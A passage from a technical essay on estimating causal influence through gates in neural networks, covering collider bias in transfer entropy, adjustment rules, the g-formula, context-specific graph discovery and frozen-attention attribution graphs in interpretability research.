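One may object that there is no bias here to correct. In network B, someone who knows only G can predict T⁺ no better than a coin toss, but learning S lets them work out U and predict T⁺ without error. This gain of 1 bit will appear again in new recordings and is not an artefact of a small sample or a poor estimator. A forecaster who ignored S would do worse. The definition does not refer to wiring, so an analyst who draws an arrow from S to T⁺ has misinterpreted a correct estimate.

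The objection is right about the estimate. James and colleagues reject transfer entropy as a measure of information flow but accept it as a measure of reduced uncertainty. Anyone forecasting a unit or compressing a recording of it has good reason to condition on the gate whenever that improves the result. The collider helps here because S and G together reveal information about the unrecorded variable U.

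The objection does not justify an arrow from S to T⁺ in network B, because changing S there would not change T⁺. The predictive gain also depends on how the network computes the gate. Replacing the gate in network B with an independent coin flip would stop S from carrying information about T⁺, even though the target's own wiring would not change. In network A, the gate is already an independent coin flip, and S still carries its full bit of information about T⁺.

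Lizier and Prokopenko defend the predictive reading as a useful concept in its own right, but they hold that transfer entropy counts as information transfer only when the source is already known to be a cause of the target. This condition makes the reading useless for discovering wiring. They show why the condition is needed with an automaton known as rule 54, in which each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two immediate neighbours. The transfer entropy from a cell two cells away was positive in many places, although nothing can travel that far in one step.

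The opposite error also occurred in the automaton. Large areas settled into a repeating pattern in which a cell's own past almost fully predicted its next value, so the transfer entropy nearly vanished, even though changing a neighbour would still have changed the cell. Averaged over the whole automaton, the causal effect of the left neighbour, computed from imposed values, was 0.523 bit. The transfer entropy from that neighbour was 0.193 bit when conditioned on the other neighbour and 16 steps of the cell's own past. It rose to 0.521 bit when Lizier and Prokopenko replaced the 16 steps with the single past value that enters the rule.

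That near match depended on conditioning only on the target's other direct causes. The same method would give the right answer for networks A and B. In A, the gate is a cause of T⁺, so the analyst would condition on it and get 1 bit. In B, the analyst would condition on U but not on the gate, and get 0 bits. But the analyst must already know which variables are direct causes, which is much of what a wiring diagram shows.

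Researchers easily slip from one reading to the other. *Modes of Information Flow* examines daily rises and falls of the S&P 500 index and 252 of its member stocks between 2000 and 2008. It reports significant intrinsic flow from the index to 80 of the stocks, but no significant flow from any stock to the index, and describes the index as driving those 80 stocks. Traders may react to the index, which is a weighted average of stock prices, but news that moves many stocks over two days would produce a similar pattern in the data.

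Tehrani-Saleh and Adami measured how serious this mistake can be in circuits with known wiring. They evolved networks of 16 binary neurons, connected by logic gates, to detect motion or locate a sound. They recorded every neuron, without noise, under every possible input, and took any positive transfer entropy between two neurons as a sign of influence.

| Task | Circuits with perfect performance | Real influences found, on average | False influences found, on average | Share of real influences found |
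|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 98 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 70% |
| Sound localization | 71 | 21.5 | 34.4 | 81% |

More than half of the inferred arrows were therefore wrong in both tasks. Some ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influenced it, which can happen when periodic signals coincide by chance. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami reconstructed the true influences from the gate logic and call the result approximate, so the comparison isn't perfect. They conditioned only on the receiving neuron's past, so these errors do not measure the effect of conditioning on a gate. The errors do show that correct predictive relationships can be a poor guide to wiring, even under ideal recording conditions.

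### Direct and total influence through a gate

When the gate is also a mediator, the analyst has to decide which influence to estimate. The University of Oxford's *Causal biases*, a chapter of teaching notes, describes how conditioning on a mediator can block all of a real effect or open a false path where there is no effect. Conditioning on a gate can do both in the same regression.

Take the gate with three roles and set c to 0, so that it no longer scales the source:

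T⁺ = γ·G + β·U + noise

As before, G is 1 when S + U is above 0, and S, U and the noise are independent standard normals. S can affect the target only by opening or closing the gate. The covariance of S and G is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282, which gives the slope in a regression on S alone.

| Predictors | Slope on S | With γ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.282γ | 0.28 |
| S and U | 0.282γ | 0.28 |
| S and G | −0.467β | −0.47 |
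| S, G and U | 0 | 0 |

The slope of 0.282γ is the total influence, the average change in T⁺ per unit of S when the gate is free to respond. The direct influence, which excludes any effect through the gate, is 0, and only the regression with all three predictors gives this value. The regression on S and G gives neither quantity because it removes the influence through the gate, as intended, but adds the false slope that an open-steps analysis gives for this gate.

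The same regression also biases the gate's coefficient, which becomes γ + 1.66β because G and S together carry information about the missing U. With γ = β = 1, an analyst would conclude that the gate's effect on the target is 2.66, when it is 1, and that the source directly inhibits the target. The false direct influence (F = 0.093) is also easier to detect than the real total influence (F = 0.029).

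Which influence to use depends on the purpose. The total influence is needed to predict what switching off S would do to the target. A circuit diagram that has separate arrows from S to G and from G to T⁺ needs the direct influence, because an extra arrow for the total would count the route through G twice. If U has not been recorded, we can still estimate the total influence here by not conditioning on the gate, because S and U are independent, but we cannot estimate the direct influence.

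When the gate scales the source again, with c = 1 and γ = β = 1, the slope on S over all steps is c/2 + 0.282γ. This slope combines the gated influence with the influence through the gate.

| Steps | Predictors | Slope on S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | S | c/2 + 0.282γ | 0.78 |
| Open | S | c − 0.467β | 0.53 |
| Closed | S | −0.467β | −0.47 |
| Open | S and U | c | 1 |
| Closed | S and U | 0 | 0 |

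Without U, the source seems to excite the target at half its real strength when the gate is open and to inhibit it when the gate is closed. The difference between the open and closed slopes is still c, because the false slope is the same in both groups and cancels. This cancellation doesn't always happen, so analysts can't rely on it to measure gating without recording co-parents.

Subtracting the closed-step slope from the open-step slope gives c here only because the threshold splits the steps in half. If the gate opens on the 10% of steps with the highest score, the false slope is −0.71β in the open steps and −0.17β in the closed ones, so the difference is c − 0.54β. If the score is the product S·U and the gate opens when it is positive, the false slopes have opposite signs and the difference is c + 1.27β. An analyst can therefore find a large difference between open and closed steps even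 when c is 0 and the gate does not scale the source.

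## Adjustment rules that avoid the bias

A conditioning set that is right for estimating one kind of influence of S on T⁺ can bias the estimate of another. An analyst may want the total influence, the direct influence with the gate held fixed, or the influence as a function of the target-side state. An analyst might use the third to learn, for example, whether an attention head passes a signal on only when the reading token is a verb.

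| Quantity | Hold fixed | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Total influence | Shared causes of S and T⁺ | The gate and everything else S affects |
| Influence with the gate held fixed | Shared causes, the gate, and every co-parent that predicts T⁺ | Anything computed from T⁺ |
| Influence as a function of the target-side state | Shared causes and that state | The gate and everything else S affects |

### The back-door criterion on a lagged graph

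Judea Pearl's back-door criterion is the standard check on a conditioning set for total influence. A set passes if S affects nothing in it and it blocks every path between S and T⁺ that begins with an arrow into S. These back-door paths carry association that S does not cause. If the set passes, comparing steps that differ in S but have the same values for the variables in the set gives the same average answer as intervening to set S.

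Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, prove a version of the adjustment rule for time series. The analyst conditions on the chosen series up to and including the step at which S is recorded. The proof assumes that setting S changes neither the past nor the other values at the same step. This holds for the hidden units of a recurrent network, because they affect one another only through the next update, and for a transformer's token states at the same depth.

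The gate fails the criterion because the network computes the gate from S. A co-parent U at the same step as S meets the criterion. The current input x, which arrives one step after S, also meets it if the network is reading a fixed text. If the network writes its own text, S can affect the next token, so x is an effect of S and the analyst has to leave it out of the adjustment.

Granger causality can lead to a different conditioning set from the one the criterion requires. In an example from Eichler and Didelez, series a Granger-causes series b unless the analyst conditions on series c, because every path between a and b runs through c. But every back-door path from a begins with series d, which influences a. To estimate the effect of a on b, the analyst must therefore condition on d, and conditioning on c is neither necessary nor sufficient. If d was not recorded, the analyst cannot estimate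 the effect from the data.

### Rule 1: for total influence, leave the gate out

Suppose an earlier unit A drives both the source and a co-parent, and S has no influence on the target:

S = A + noise, U = A + noise, T⁺ = U + noise

All the noises are independent, and they and A have variance 1. The gate score is S + U.

| Held fixed | Slope on S |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| A | 0 |
| U | 0 |
| Exact score | −1 |
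| Exact score and A | −1 |

With nothing held fixed, the back-door path S ← A → U → T⁺ makes S look excitatory. Holding either A or U fixed blocks this path. Holding the gate score fixed replaces the false excitation with a stronger false inhibition, and holding A fixed as well doesn't help, because the score and S still determine U exactly.

The usual conditioning set, the target's own past, may contain neither A nor U. So besides leaving out the gate, an analysis needs to condition on the shared causes or on the variables through which they reach T⁺. In a recurrent network that reads a fixed text, the current input and all hidden units other than S are enough, because these and S are the only direct causes of T⁺.

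If a shared cause went unrecorded, Pearl's front-door criterion sometimes offers another way to estimate the total influence. It requires a recorded mediator that carries all of the influence from S to T⁺, and holding S fixed must block every back-door path between the mediator and T⁺. A gate G with an unrecorded co-parent U fails the second requirement because the path G ← U → T⁺ does not pass through S.

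The total influence of S on T⁺ can be zero even when the network has a connection from S to T⁺, because a gate that flips the sign of the influence can make it average to zero. To detect such an influence, the analyst has to let the estimate vary with another variable, and a target-side input to the gate is a safer choice than the gate itself.

### Rule 2: if the gate must be in, include its co-parents

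Some questions require conditioning on the gate, such as whether S has a connection to T⁺ besides the one through G. The analyst must then also condition on every co-parent that predicts T⁺ by a route other than the gate, but can leave out co-parents that feed only the gate.

Adjusting for only some of the relevant co-parents may remove little of the bias. Let the score be S + U₁ + U₂ and let T⁺ = U₁ + U₂ + noise, where S, U₁, U₂ and the noise are independent with variance 1. With the exact score held fixed, S has a false slope of −1. Adding U₁ leaves the slope at −1, because the score, S and U₁ together determine U₂. F falls only from 0.51 to 0.41. Among the steps where the score is positive, adding U₁ changes the slope from −0.54 to −0.37, and only adding both co-parents brings it to zero.

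For an attention weight, the list covers units on the query side, at the source position and at the competing tokens, which can total many thousands. A linear regression needs more time steps than predictors, and a transfer entropy estimator usually needs far more.

If C contains all the co-parents, the gate is an exact function of S and C. Also conditioning on the gate can then lower the transfer entropy but not raise it, so an analyst should add the gate only when the question is about influence with the gate held fixed.

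### Exact gates leave little of the source to compare

Estimating a slope on S requires comparing time steps that differ in S but match on every variable held fixed. A network that computes its gates without noise may never produce such steps. For example, if the gate is G = σ(S + U), fixing G and U also fixes S, so the slope cannot be estimated from a recording of any length.

A threshold gate removes only part of the variation. Suppose S is standard normal and independent of U, the gate opens when S + U > 0, and T⁺ equals S plus noise of variance 1. The true slope of T⁺ on S is 1 at every value of U.

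| U | Share of steps with the gate open | Variance of S in the open steps | F in the open steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At U = −2, the gate opens only when S is above 2. Few steps meet that condition and S hardly varies among them, so estimating the slope as precisely as an ungated analysis would takes nearly 400 times as many steps at that value of U. F also falls from 0.63 to 0.11 as U falls, which looks like gating by U. The slope does not change, so it is the better number to report here.

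Holding many other units fixed can remove the variation in S even without a gate. If 500 units are all linear functions of the same ten input features, almost any ten of them determine the rest. At the bottom of a transformer, a token's identity and position determine its whole state. A few entries of that state are usually enough to identify the token, which fixes S.

Before estimating any influence, the analyst can check how well the variables held fixed in the analysis predict S. If they explain 99% of the variance of S, the slope needs about 100 times as many steps for the same precision. A flexible model is safer for this check than a linear one, which can miss a nonlinear dependence. If the flexible model explains almost all the variance of S, collecting more of the same data is pointless, and the analyst has to change S or the gate by intervention.

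### Rule 3: hold the remainder score fixed

The remainder score R is often a practical substitute for the gate. For an additive gate, the score is w·S + R, so anyone with the network's weights can compute R by subtracting w·S from the score. R is a single number, even if hundreds of co-parents contribute to it.

Conditioning on R does not open the path S → G ← U → T⁺, because R is not an effect of S and the gate G remains an unconditioned collider. If S is independent of the gate's other inputs, it is also independent of them given R, so this path cannot produce a false influence.

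Conditioning on R shows how the influence of S varies with the rest of the gate's input, with the gate still free to respond to S. Let the gate open when S + R is above 0, with S and R independent standard normals, and let

T⁺ = G·S + R + noise

The slope on S is 0.13 at R = −2, 0.50 at R = 0 and 0.87 at R = 2, correctly showing that the influence grows as the other inputs push the gate open. Splitting the same record by the gate's value would falsely make S look inhibitory in the steps where the gate is closed. When w·S is small compared with the variation in R, the remainder score nearly determines the gate, and the slope at a given R approaches the influence at a fixed gate.

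In attention, the effect of S on the score depends on the query, so the analyst needs two numbers. The log-odds of the weight can be written as

a·S + R

where a is the entry of x_q·W that multiplies S, and R contains the rest of the score minus the log-sum over competing tokens. Both come directly from the model's activations and weights. Many models rescale a token's state before computing its key, and S should then be the rescaled entry, since changing the original value also shifts the other entries.

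R has a weakness, however. It is itself a sum of several inputs, so it can be a collider too. Let A, B and the noise be independent with variance 1, and let

S = A + noise, R = A + B, T⁺ = B

S has no influence on T⁺, and the two are uncorrelated. Their covariance with R is 1 in both cases, and S and R each have variance 2. The slope on S, with R held fixed, is therefore

−(1 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2 − 1²) = −1/3

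Holding the remainder score R fixed gives an F of ln 1.5, or 0.41, because it opens the path S ← A → R ← B → T⁺. This error is called M-bias after the shape of the path when drawn. Holding the full score S + R fixed gives a slope of −1 and an F of 0.92, so using the remainder score instead reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

*To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014), which derives exact formulas for M-bias, cites earlier analyses and simulations that found it small in many realistic settings. The bias tends to be small because the correlations along the four arrows multiply. If all variables have variance 1 and each correlation is 0.5, the false slope is only −0.07. But in a recurrent layer, S and the gate's other inputs all depend on the same previous state, so some of these correlations may be high.

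The remedy is to include shared ancestors. For M-shaped graphs in general, *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) advises either leaving the collider out or controlling for it together with at least one of its two causes. In the example, adding A or B to the regression with R brings the slope on S to zero. In a network, A stands for earlier activity that drives both S and the gate. Holding all that activity fixed can also fix S, so the check on the remaining variation in S applies here too.

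### Learning which links depend on a context

The rules so far assume the analyst knows which variables affect the gate. Günther and colleagues tried to learn the graph from data in which a recorded context variable switches links on and off. Their context variable can depend on other variables, as soil moisture does in their climate example, so analysing one context at a time can create selection bias.

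They also describe a support problem, in which a link seems to disappear in one context because its cause takes too narrow a range of values there. A simple version has a gate that opens when S is above 0 and a target

T⁺ = max(S, 0) + noise

The slope on S is 1 in the open steps and 0 in the closed steps, even though the formula for T⁺ does not contain the gate. With the gate held closed, setting S to 2 would still change the target. Adjusting for co-parents doesn't help because this gate has none.

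Günther and colleagues define two graphs for each context to distinguish the two situations. The descriptive graph contains the links that matter over the range of values in that context. The physical graph contains the links that remain in the mechanisms when an intervention sets the context, judged over the range of values in the whole dataset. In the example, the link from S to T⁺ is missing from the descriptive graph of the closed context but present in its physical graph.

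Their method modifies the PC algorithm, a standard search procedure that starts with a link between every pair of variables. For each pair, the algorithm looks for a separating set, meaning a set of other variables that, when held fixed, makes the two independent. It deletes the link as soon as one test finds such a set. The modified algorithm tests within a single context only when the candidate separating set contains the context variable. Otherwise, it uses all the data.

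This rule distinguishes the two kinds of link as long as no variable is both a cause and an effect of the context. A link that the context really switches off ends at a variable the context affects directly, so the context variable belongs in the separating set. A false link created by selection joins causes of the context, and some set without the context variable separates them in the full data.

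With perfect tests, the method provably finds the right links for each context, though not their directions. The proof assumes that:

- the data include every common cause;
- the context variable takes finitely many values and is directly involved in every change it is supposed to explain;
- links within one context never form a cycle, and combining the contexts creates no cycle through the context variable or its causes, and no cycle longer than two links elsewhere;
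- independence in the data always reflects a missing link, an assumption known as faithfulness.

Günther and colleagues simulated linear systems of eight variables at a link density of 0.4 and thresholded one variable to serve as the context. Ten of their 100 attempts failed to produce a usable system. They compared the adaptive method with PC on each context separately (masking), PC on all the data (pooling), and a baseline that kept only the links found by both masking and pooling.

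For individual contexts, the adaptive method reported fewer false links than masking, both when no links were known in advance and when the variables affected by the context were known. Pooling cannot show which links belong to which context. The baseline did slightly worse than the adaptive method, apparently because it ran more tests on limited data. When every link to and from the context was known in advance, masking found the most real links but also reported the most false ones.

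Without prior knowledge of the context's own links, false links became much more common for both the adaptive method and the baseline. Günther and colleagues attribute this mainly to the independence test, and false links became rarer for all methods with a more flexible test. For example, when a coin flip sets the gate and S averages zero, opening the gate raises the variance of T⁺ but does not change its mean. A test for correlation between G and T⁺ therefore misses the link, and the algorithm never tests for gating at that target.

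The method also performed less well with cycles. When Günther and colleagues forced the combined graph to contain them, the differences between methods narrowed, and at 3,000 samples masking produced fewer false links than the adaptive method. Longer cycles can prevent the algorithm from running a necessary test, because the context may have no direct link to either variable in the pair. The baseline avoids this problem but requires more tests.

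The paper's proof and simulations do not cover time series, which it leaves to future work. A separate node for each unit at each step would remove the cycles, but a gate computed exactly from its inputs can still violate faithfulness. If the recording contains all of those inputs, holding them fixed also fixes the gate, so the gate looks independent of T⁺ even when it affects T⁺. Günther and colleagues sketch an extension for contexts computed exactly from recorded variables but have not tested it.

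### Contexts that nobody recorded

Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, address the case where the context variable is missing. They test each link directly by cutting the record into blocks, measuring the dependence in each block and checking whether it is present in all of them, some or none. Earlier methods typically divide the record into regimes before searching for a graph in each. With direct testing, the analyst doesn't have to sort steps by a gate, and a change in one link doesn't require splitting the data for all the others.

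In preliminary experiments on time series with five variables and one link that switched on and off, the best version of the method found 71% of the switching links, and 92% of those it reported were real. With ten variables and two switching links, it found 50%, and 90% of those it reported were real. For Regime-PCMCI, an existing method, at most 46% of the reported switching links were real in the first setting and at most 8% in the second.

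These contexts depended only on time, so the experiments do not test gates driven by the units under study. Rabel and Runge warn that with such gates, selection can make a link between two causes of the context appear to switch. They suggest restricting the tests to variables that are definitely not causes of the context, or adapting the rule of Günther and colleagues. Their current method can detect the effect of an unrecorded gate that changes slowly, but it cannot identify which variable controls the gate. If a gate opened and closed at every token, the method would find no long stretches in one state.

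### Taking the minimum over all conditioning sets

When the graph is unknown, an analyst might try every conditioning set and keep the lowest transfer entropy, as *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* proposes. This avoids the false influence created by conditioning on a collider gate, but it also misses the real influence of S on T⁺ when T⁺ = S XOR G and G is a fair coin flip.

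The result also depends on how often the gate is open. If G is 1 on 80% of steps and S is a fair bit, the minimum for S rises from zero to 0.28 bit, even though the wiring is unchanged. The paper cites this case as evidence that, under its definition of a cause, whether a variable counts as one depends on the distribution of the other inputs.

Real influences can also vanish when the gate does not scale any influence. If the gate score is S + U, and S and U affect the target equally, conditioning on the exact score creates a false influence that cancels the real one. The minimum over the candidate conditioning sets occurs at this set, so the result is zero. Excluding the gate and its score from the candidate sets prevents this error, but it requires knowing the wiring, which taking the minimum was supposed to make unnecessary.

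The paper's remedy for the XOR case is to test sources jointly. The pair of S and G carries 1 bit about T⁺, so it counts as a joint cause even though neither member counts alone. In the look-alike network where G = S XOR U and T⁺ = U, the pair also carries 1 bit. If the recording includes U, conditioning on U reduces this to zero and the method rejects the pair. If the recording omits U, the method accepts the pair even though it has no influence on the target.

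Trying every set soon becomes impossible. Twenty other units give more than a million conditioning sets for each source, and each additional unit doubles the number. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low, which makes weak influences harder to find.

### Lags longer than one step

Over two or more steps, the network computes gates between the source and the target value. An intermediate gate can both carry influence forward and be a collider, so neither adjusting for it nor omitting it is always right.

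Eichler and Didelez give a linear example with an intermediate variable in this position. With all coefficients set to 1, and an unrecorded Z acting on both later variables, it reduces to:

M = S + Z + noise

target two steps after S = M + Z + noise

All the independent parts have the same variance. S influences the target only through M, and its total influence is 1. A regression on both M and S gives M a coefficient of 1.5 and S a coefficient of −0.5, so an analyst would wrongly infer a direct inhibitory connection from S to the target that bypasses M. The two coefficients still combine to the right total (1.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 1), but this calculation relies on fixed linear coefficients, which a gate does not have. Regressing the target on S without M gives 1 directly.

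Leaving out everything after S is therefore sufficient when the question concerns the source at a single step and the conditioning set blocks the back-door paths. It is not sufficient when the analyst wants the separate influences of the source at two steps, as in a Granger regression with several lags. Let S₁ and S₂ be the source's values at successive steps, and let L be the score of a gate computed between them:

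L = S₁ + U

S₂ = L + noise

target = S₂ + U + noise

S₁, U and the noises are independent with variance 1, and U is unrecorded. If someone set both source values directly, only S₂ would have an effect.

| Method | Influence of S₁ | Influence of S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on S₁ and S₂ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Regression on S₁, S₂ and L | −1 | 1 |
| g-formula | 0 | 1 |

If we don't adjust for L, U biases the estimate for S₂ because U affects both S₂ and the target. Adjusting for L corrects the estimate for S₂ but opens the path S₁ → L ← U → target, which biases the estimate for S₁.

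The statistician James Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. It predicts the target from all the recorded variables and then averages over the values that the intermediate variable would take after S₁ was set:

E[target | set S₁ = s₁, S₂ = s₂] = sum over l of E[target | s₁, l, s₂] · P(l | s₁)

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. In the example, the regression predicts S₂ + L − S₁. When S₁ is set to s₁, L averages s₁ because U averages zero. Substituting this average gives s₂ + s₁ − s₁ = s₂, the correct result. Using the coefficient of S₁ from the ordinary regression as its effect is wrong because that coefficient holds L fixed, whereas L changes with S₁.

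With more steps, the analyst repeats the averaging for each intermediate gate in order. At every step, the recorded past must block all back-door paths from the source's current value to the target, and the source must still vary given that past. If S₂ always equaled L, no steps in the data would have the same L but different S₂, so the g-formula could not separate their influences. Eichler and Didelez leave open how to use their graphs for interventions at several steps.

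### Choosing a conditioning set

1. Write down the inputs to the gate and to T⁺ from the architecture's formulas. Exclude any gate computed from T⁺.
2. For total influence, leave out the gate and everything else S affects. Hold fixed the shared causes of S and T⁺, or the variables through which they reach T⁺.
3. To see how the influence depends on the target side, hold fixed a target-side unit or the remainder score, together with shared ancestors. For attention, hold fixed both the remainder and the coefficient that multiplies S. Report the slope at several values.
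4. If the question requires a fixed gate, add every co-parent that predicts T⁺. If an important one is missing from the recording, do not interpret the result as wiring.
5. For the source's separate influences at several steps, use the g-formula.
6. In every case, check how much S still varies given everything held fixed. If almost no variation remains, or if an influence appears only after adding the gate, intervene on the network before drawing an arrow.

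## Freezing the gate and measuring local sensitivity

An experimenter who controls a network can open a gate instead of waiting for it to open, and the two methods can give different results. In the threshold example, where the source has no influence on the target, keeping only the steps at which the gate opened by itself gives S a slope of −0.467β, while setting the gate open at every step gives a slope of 0.

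When the gate G opens by itself, its value carries information about the co-parent U. Opening it experimentally removes the arrows from S and U into G in the causal graph but leaves the arrows from G to other variables. G is then no longer a collider, so U averages 0 whatever the value of S.

Freezing the gate closes only this path. If an earlier unit drives both S and U, and U drives the target, S and T⁺ stay correlated through that unit even when the gate is frozen. Removing this correlation requires setting S as well.

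To measure local sensitivity, the experimenter can run the same step twice with different values of S, keep everything else the same, including the gate, and take the difference in T⁺. In the threshold example, this difference is 0 at every step. The experimenter can safely sort the differences by gate value because the two runs of each step have the same U. Freezing each gate at the value it already had, while changing nothing else, doesn't help because it reproduces the original record, and sorting that record by gate value gives −0.467β again.

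The same procedure separates the exclusive-or networks A and B, because flipping S with the gate held fixed flips T⁺ only in A. A single step is enough, whereas no recording could have told them apart.

### Attention patterns as constants

Interpretability researchers routinely freeze gates, though mainly to simplify the model's arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a form of attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a language model takes to reach its next word on one prompt. The method replaces the model's feed-forward networks with a substitute built from interpretable features and holds all attention weights at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's strength times a derivative, computed with the attention weights treated as constants.

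Freezing the gate avoids selecting on it, because the calculation uses a single prompt rather than comparing prompts with similar attention weights. But the graph omits any influence a feature has by changing where the heads attend. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph gives the word "National" very little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly contributed to the attention patterns. They also found many prompts for which this omission made the graphs "essentially useless".

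Freezing attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both hold attention patterns constant when they compute their graphs.

### Recovering influence through attention

A graph with frozen attention does not show which heads carried a signal between two tokens, or why those heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues addressed both omissions. To find the heads, they split each connection between a source feature and a target feature into one part per head:

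part = attention weight × source strength × target strength × fixed factor

The fixed factor comes from the head's weights and measures how well the head converts the source feature's direction into the target feature's. The formula treats the attention weight as a constant. Query-key attributions explain that weight by listing the pairs of features that raised or lowered the attention score.

They applied this to the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name. The attributions showed two earlier steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match a first-name feature in the query with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" in the key, which records that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the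 final "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and particularly to the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested such explanations by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys, as described earlier, required steering roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it and compensates. They left a fuller test for future work.

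For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the original graph connected the letter "B" in the list of options directly to the answer "B". The attributions showed that the responsible heads responded to a "correct answer" feature, which was active on the tokens of option B. Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature on option B and, in some runs, also added it to option A or C. They regard the results as validating the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because model activity that their features did not capture obscured the inputs from other tokens.

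Steering on the query side also worked. The model answers "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit". Weakening the query's "opposite" features made it start predicting words similar in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

The attributions still leave out the competition between tokens. Kamath and colleagues could compute attributions for the competing tokens, but they had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. In *HeadVis*, the same team (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) still examined one pair of tokens at a time. They note that a head could attend to token A if it is present and otherwise to token B, simply by giving A a higher score, and that their method would not reveal this.

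Franco and colleagues do include the competition, because they trace the softmax weight itself. They use integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual input. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead reduces the number of pairs to examine by training a model to attend to fewer tokens. To account for 90% of a connection's attribution, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs on average than ordinary GPT-2, and 3.4 times fewer heads.

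### The two terms of the derivative

A small example shows how much a frozen gate can omit. Let

T⁺ = c·G·S, with G = σ(w·S + u·T)

Raising S slightly sends more signal through the gate and also moves the gate itself. The derivative has one term for each effect:

sensitivity to S = c·G + c·S·w·G·(1 − G)

The signal term is c·G, and the gate term is the rest of the sensitivity. G·(1 − G) is the slope of the sigmoid. At S = 1, w = 2 and a gate score of 0, G is 0.5 and both terms equal c/2. Freezing the gate leaves only the signal term, which in this case is half of the true sensitivity.

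A finite change confirms this. Raising S from 1 to 1.1 raises G from 0.50 to 0.55 and T⁺ from 0.50c to about 0.605c. With the gate frozen, T⁺ would rise only to 0.55c.

The next table keeps S = 1 and w = 2 and varies the target's contribution to the score. Sensitivities are in units of c.

| Gate score | Signal term | Gate term | Sensitivity | Share left with a frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
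| −4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 34% |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 97% |

The gate term is w·S·(1 − G) times the signal term. Freezing the gate therefore omits little of the sensitivity when the gate is wide open, but it omits about two thirds of a small sensitivity when the gate is nearly closed. If w is −2 instead, the two terms cancel at a score of 0, so the source has no local influence, but the calculation with a frozen gate still gives c/2.

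An attribution graph would not reveal the problem. With the gate frozen, S contributes c·G·S, which is all of T⁺, so the contributions add up exactly even though half of the sensitivity is missing.

For an attention head, let a be the amount that one unit of S adds to the source token's score. The sensitivity of the head's output to S is then

weight × (change in the source token's value per unit of S) + weight × a × (source token's value − head's output)

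The gate term depends on the difference between the source token's value and the head's current output. Suppose the head splits its attention equally between two tokens, a is 2, and the source token's value is 1 and rises by 1 per unit of S. The signal term is 0.5. The gate term is 0.5 if the other token's value is 0, as in the sigmoid example. It is 1 if the other value is −1, and 0 if the other value is also 1, because shifting attention between equal values does not change the output.

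Automatic differentiation of the network gives the sum of the two terms. Treating the gate as a constant gives the signal term, and subtracting this from the sum gives the gate term.

### Derivatives of a fitted model

These derivatives must come from the network's equations, because a model fitted to recordings can reproduce the collider bias. In the additive example, a model that predicts T⁺ from S and the exact gate score has a derivative of −β with respect to S, although the derivative in the network is 0.

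In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) state conditions under which the derivatives of a fitted model recover the network's connections. They train a transformer to forecast several time series and measure how sensitive its forecast of one series is to the past of another. For Gaussian noise of constant variance, this measure is the average squared derivative. Squaring keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, so a gate that switches a coefficient between c and −c gives c² instead of 0.

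They prove that this measure is positive exactly where a direct influence exists, provided that:

- no unrecorded variable creates a false dependence between a series and one that does not cause it;
- no series affects another within the same time step;
- the forecasting window includes every direct cause;
- independence in the data always reflects a missing link.

Including the gate score as one of the series, at the same step as S, violates the condition on effects within a step. In the additive example, the measure is then β² for a source that has no effect. Wang and colleagues also avoid using raw attention weights as evidence of influence, since a token with a large weight may not have a large effect on the output.

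### Granger causality maps

A single derivative ignores how much the source varies and how noisy the target is, both of which affect Granger causality. A Granger causality map combines the derivative with these quantities, giving a separate value for every state of the system. Barnett, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Granger Causality Maps for Langevin Systems*, derive the maps for systems that run in continuous time:

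change in y = f(y)·dt + noise

Here y is the list of all units' values and f gives their rates of change. A gate computed from y is part of f, not a separate variable. At each state, the method takes the derivative of every rate of change with respect to every unit, treats the system as linear with those coefficients, and calculates the Granger causality of that linear system. It doesn't have to sort states by gate value, because the derivatives already vary with the gate.

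The influence of unit j on unit i, given all other units, is

rate = J² × P ÷ Σ

J is the sensitivity of unit i's rate of change to unit j, and Σ is the variance of the noise in unit i. P is the remaining uncertainty about unit j given the past of all the other units, and it comes from solving a quadratic equation. The result measures F per unit of time and is twice the corresponding transfer entropy rate.

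Let the gated signal c·G·S from the previous example, with c = 1, now feed the target's rate of change. Suppose the system has only these two units, S decays at rate 1 without input from T, and each unit has independent noise of variance 1. The formula then becomes

rate = √(1 + J²) − 1

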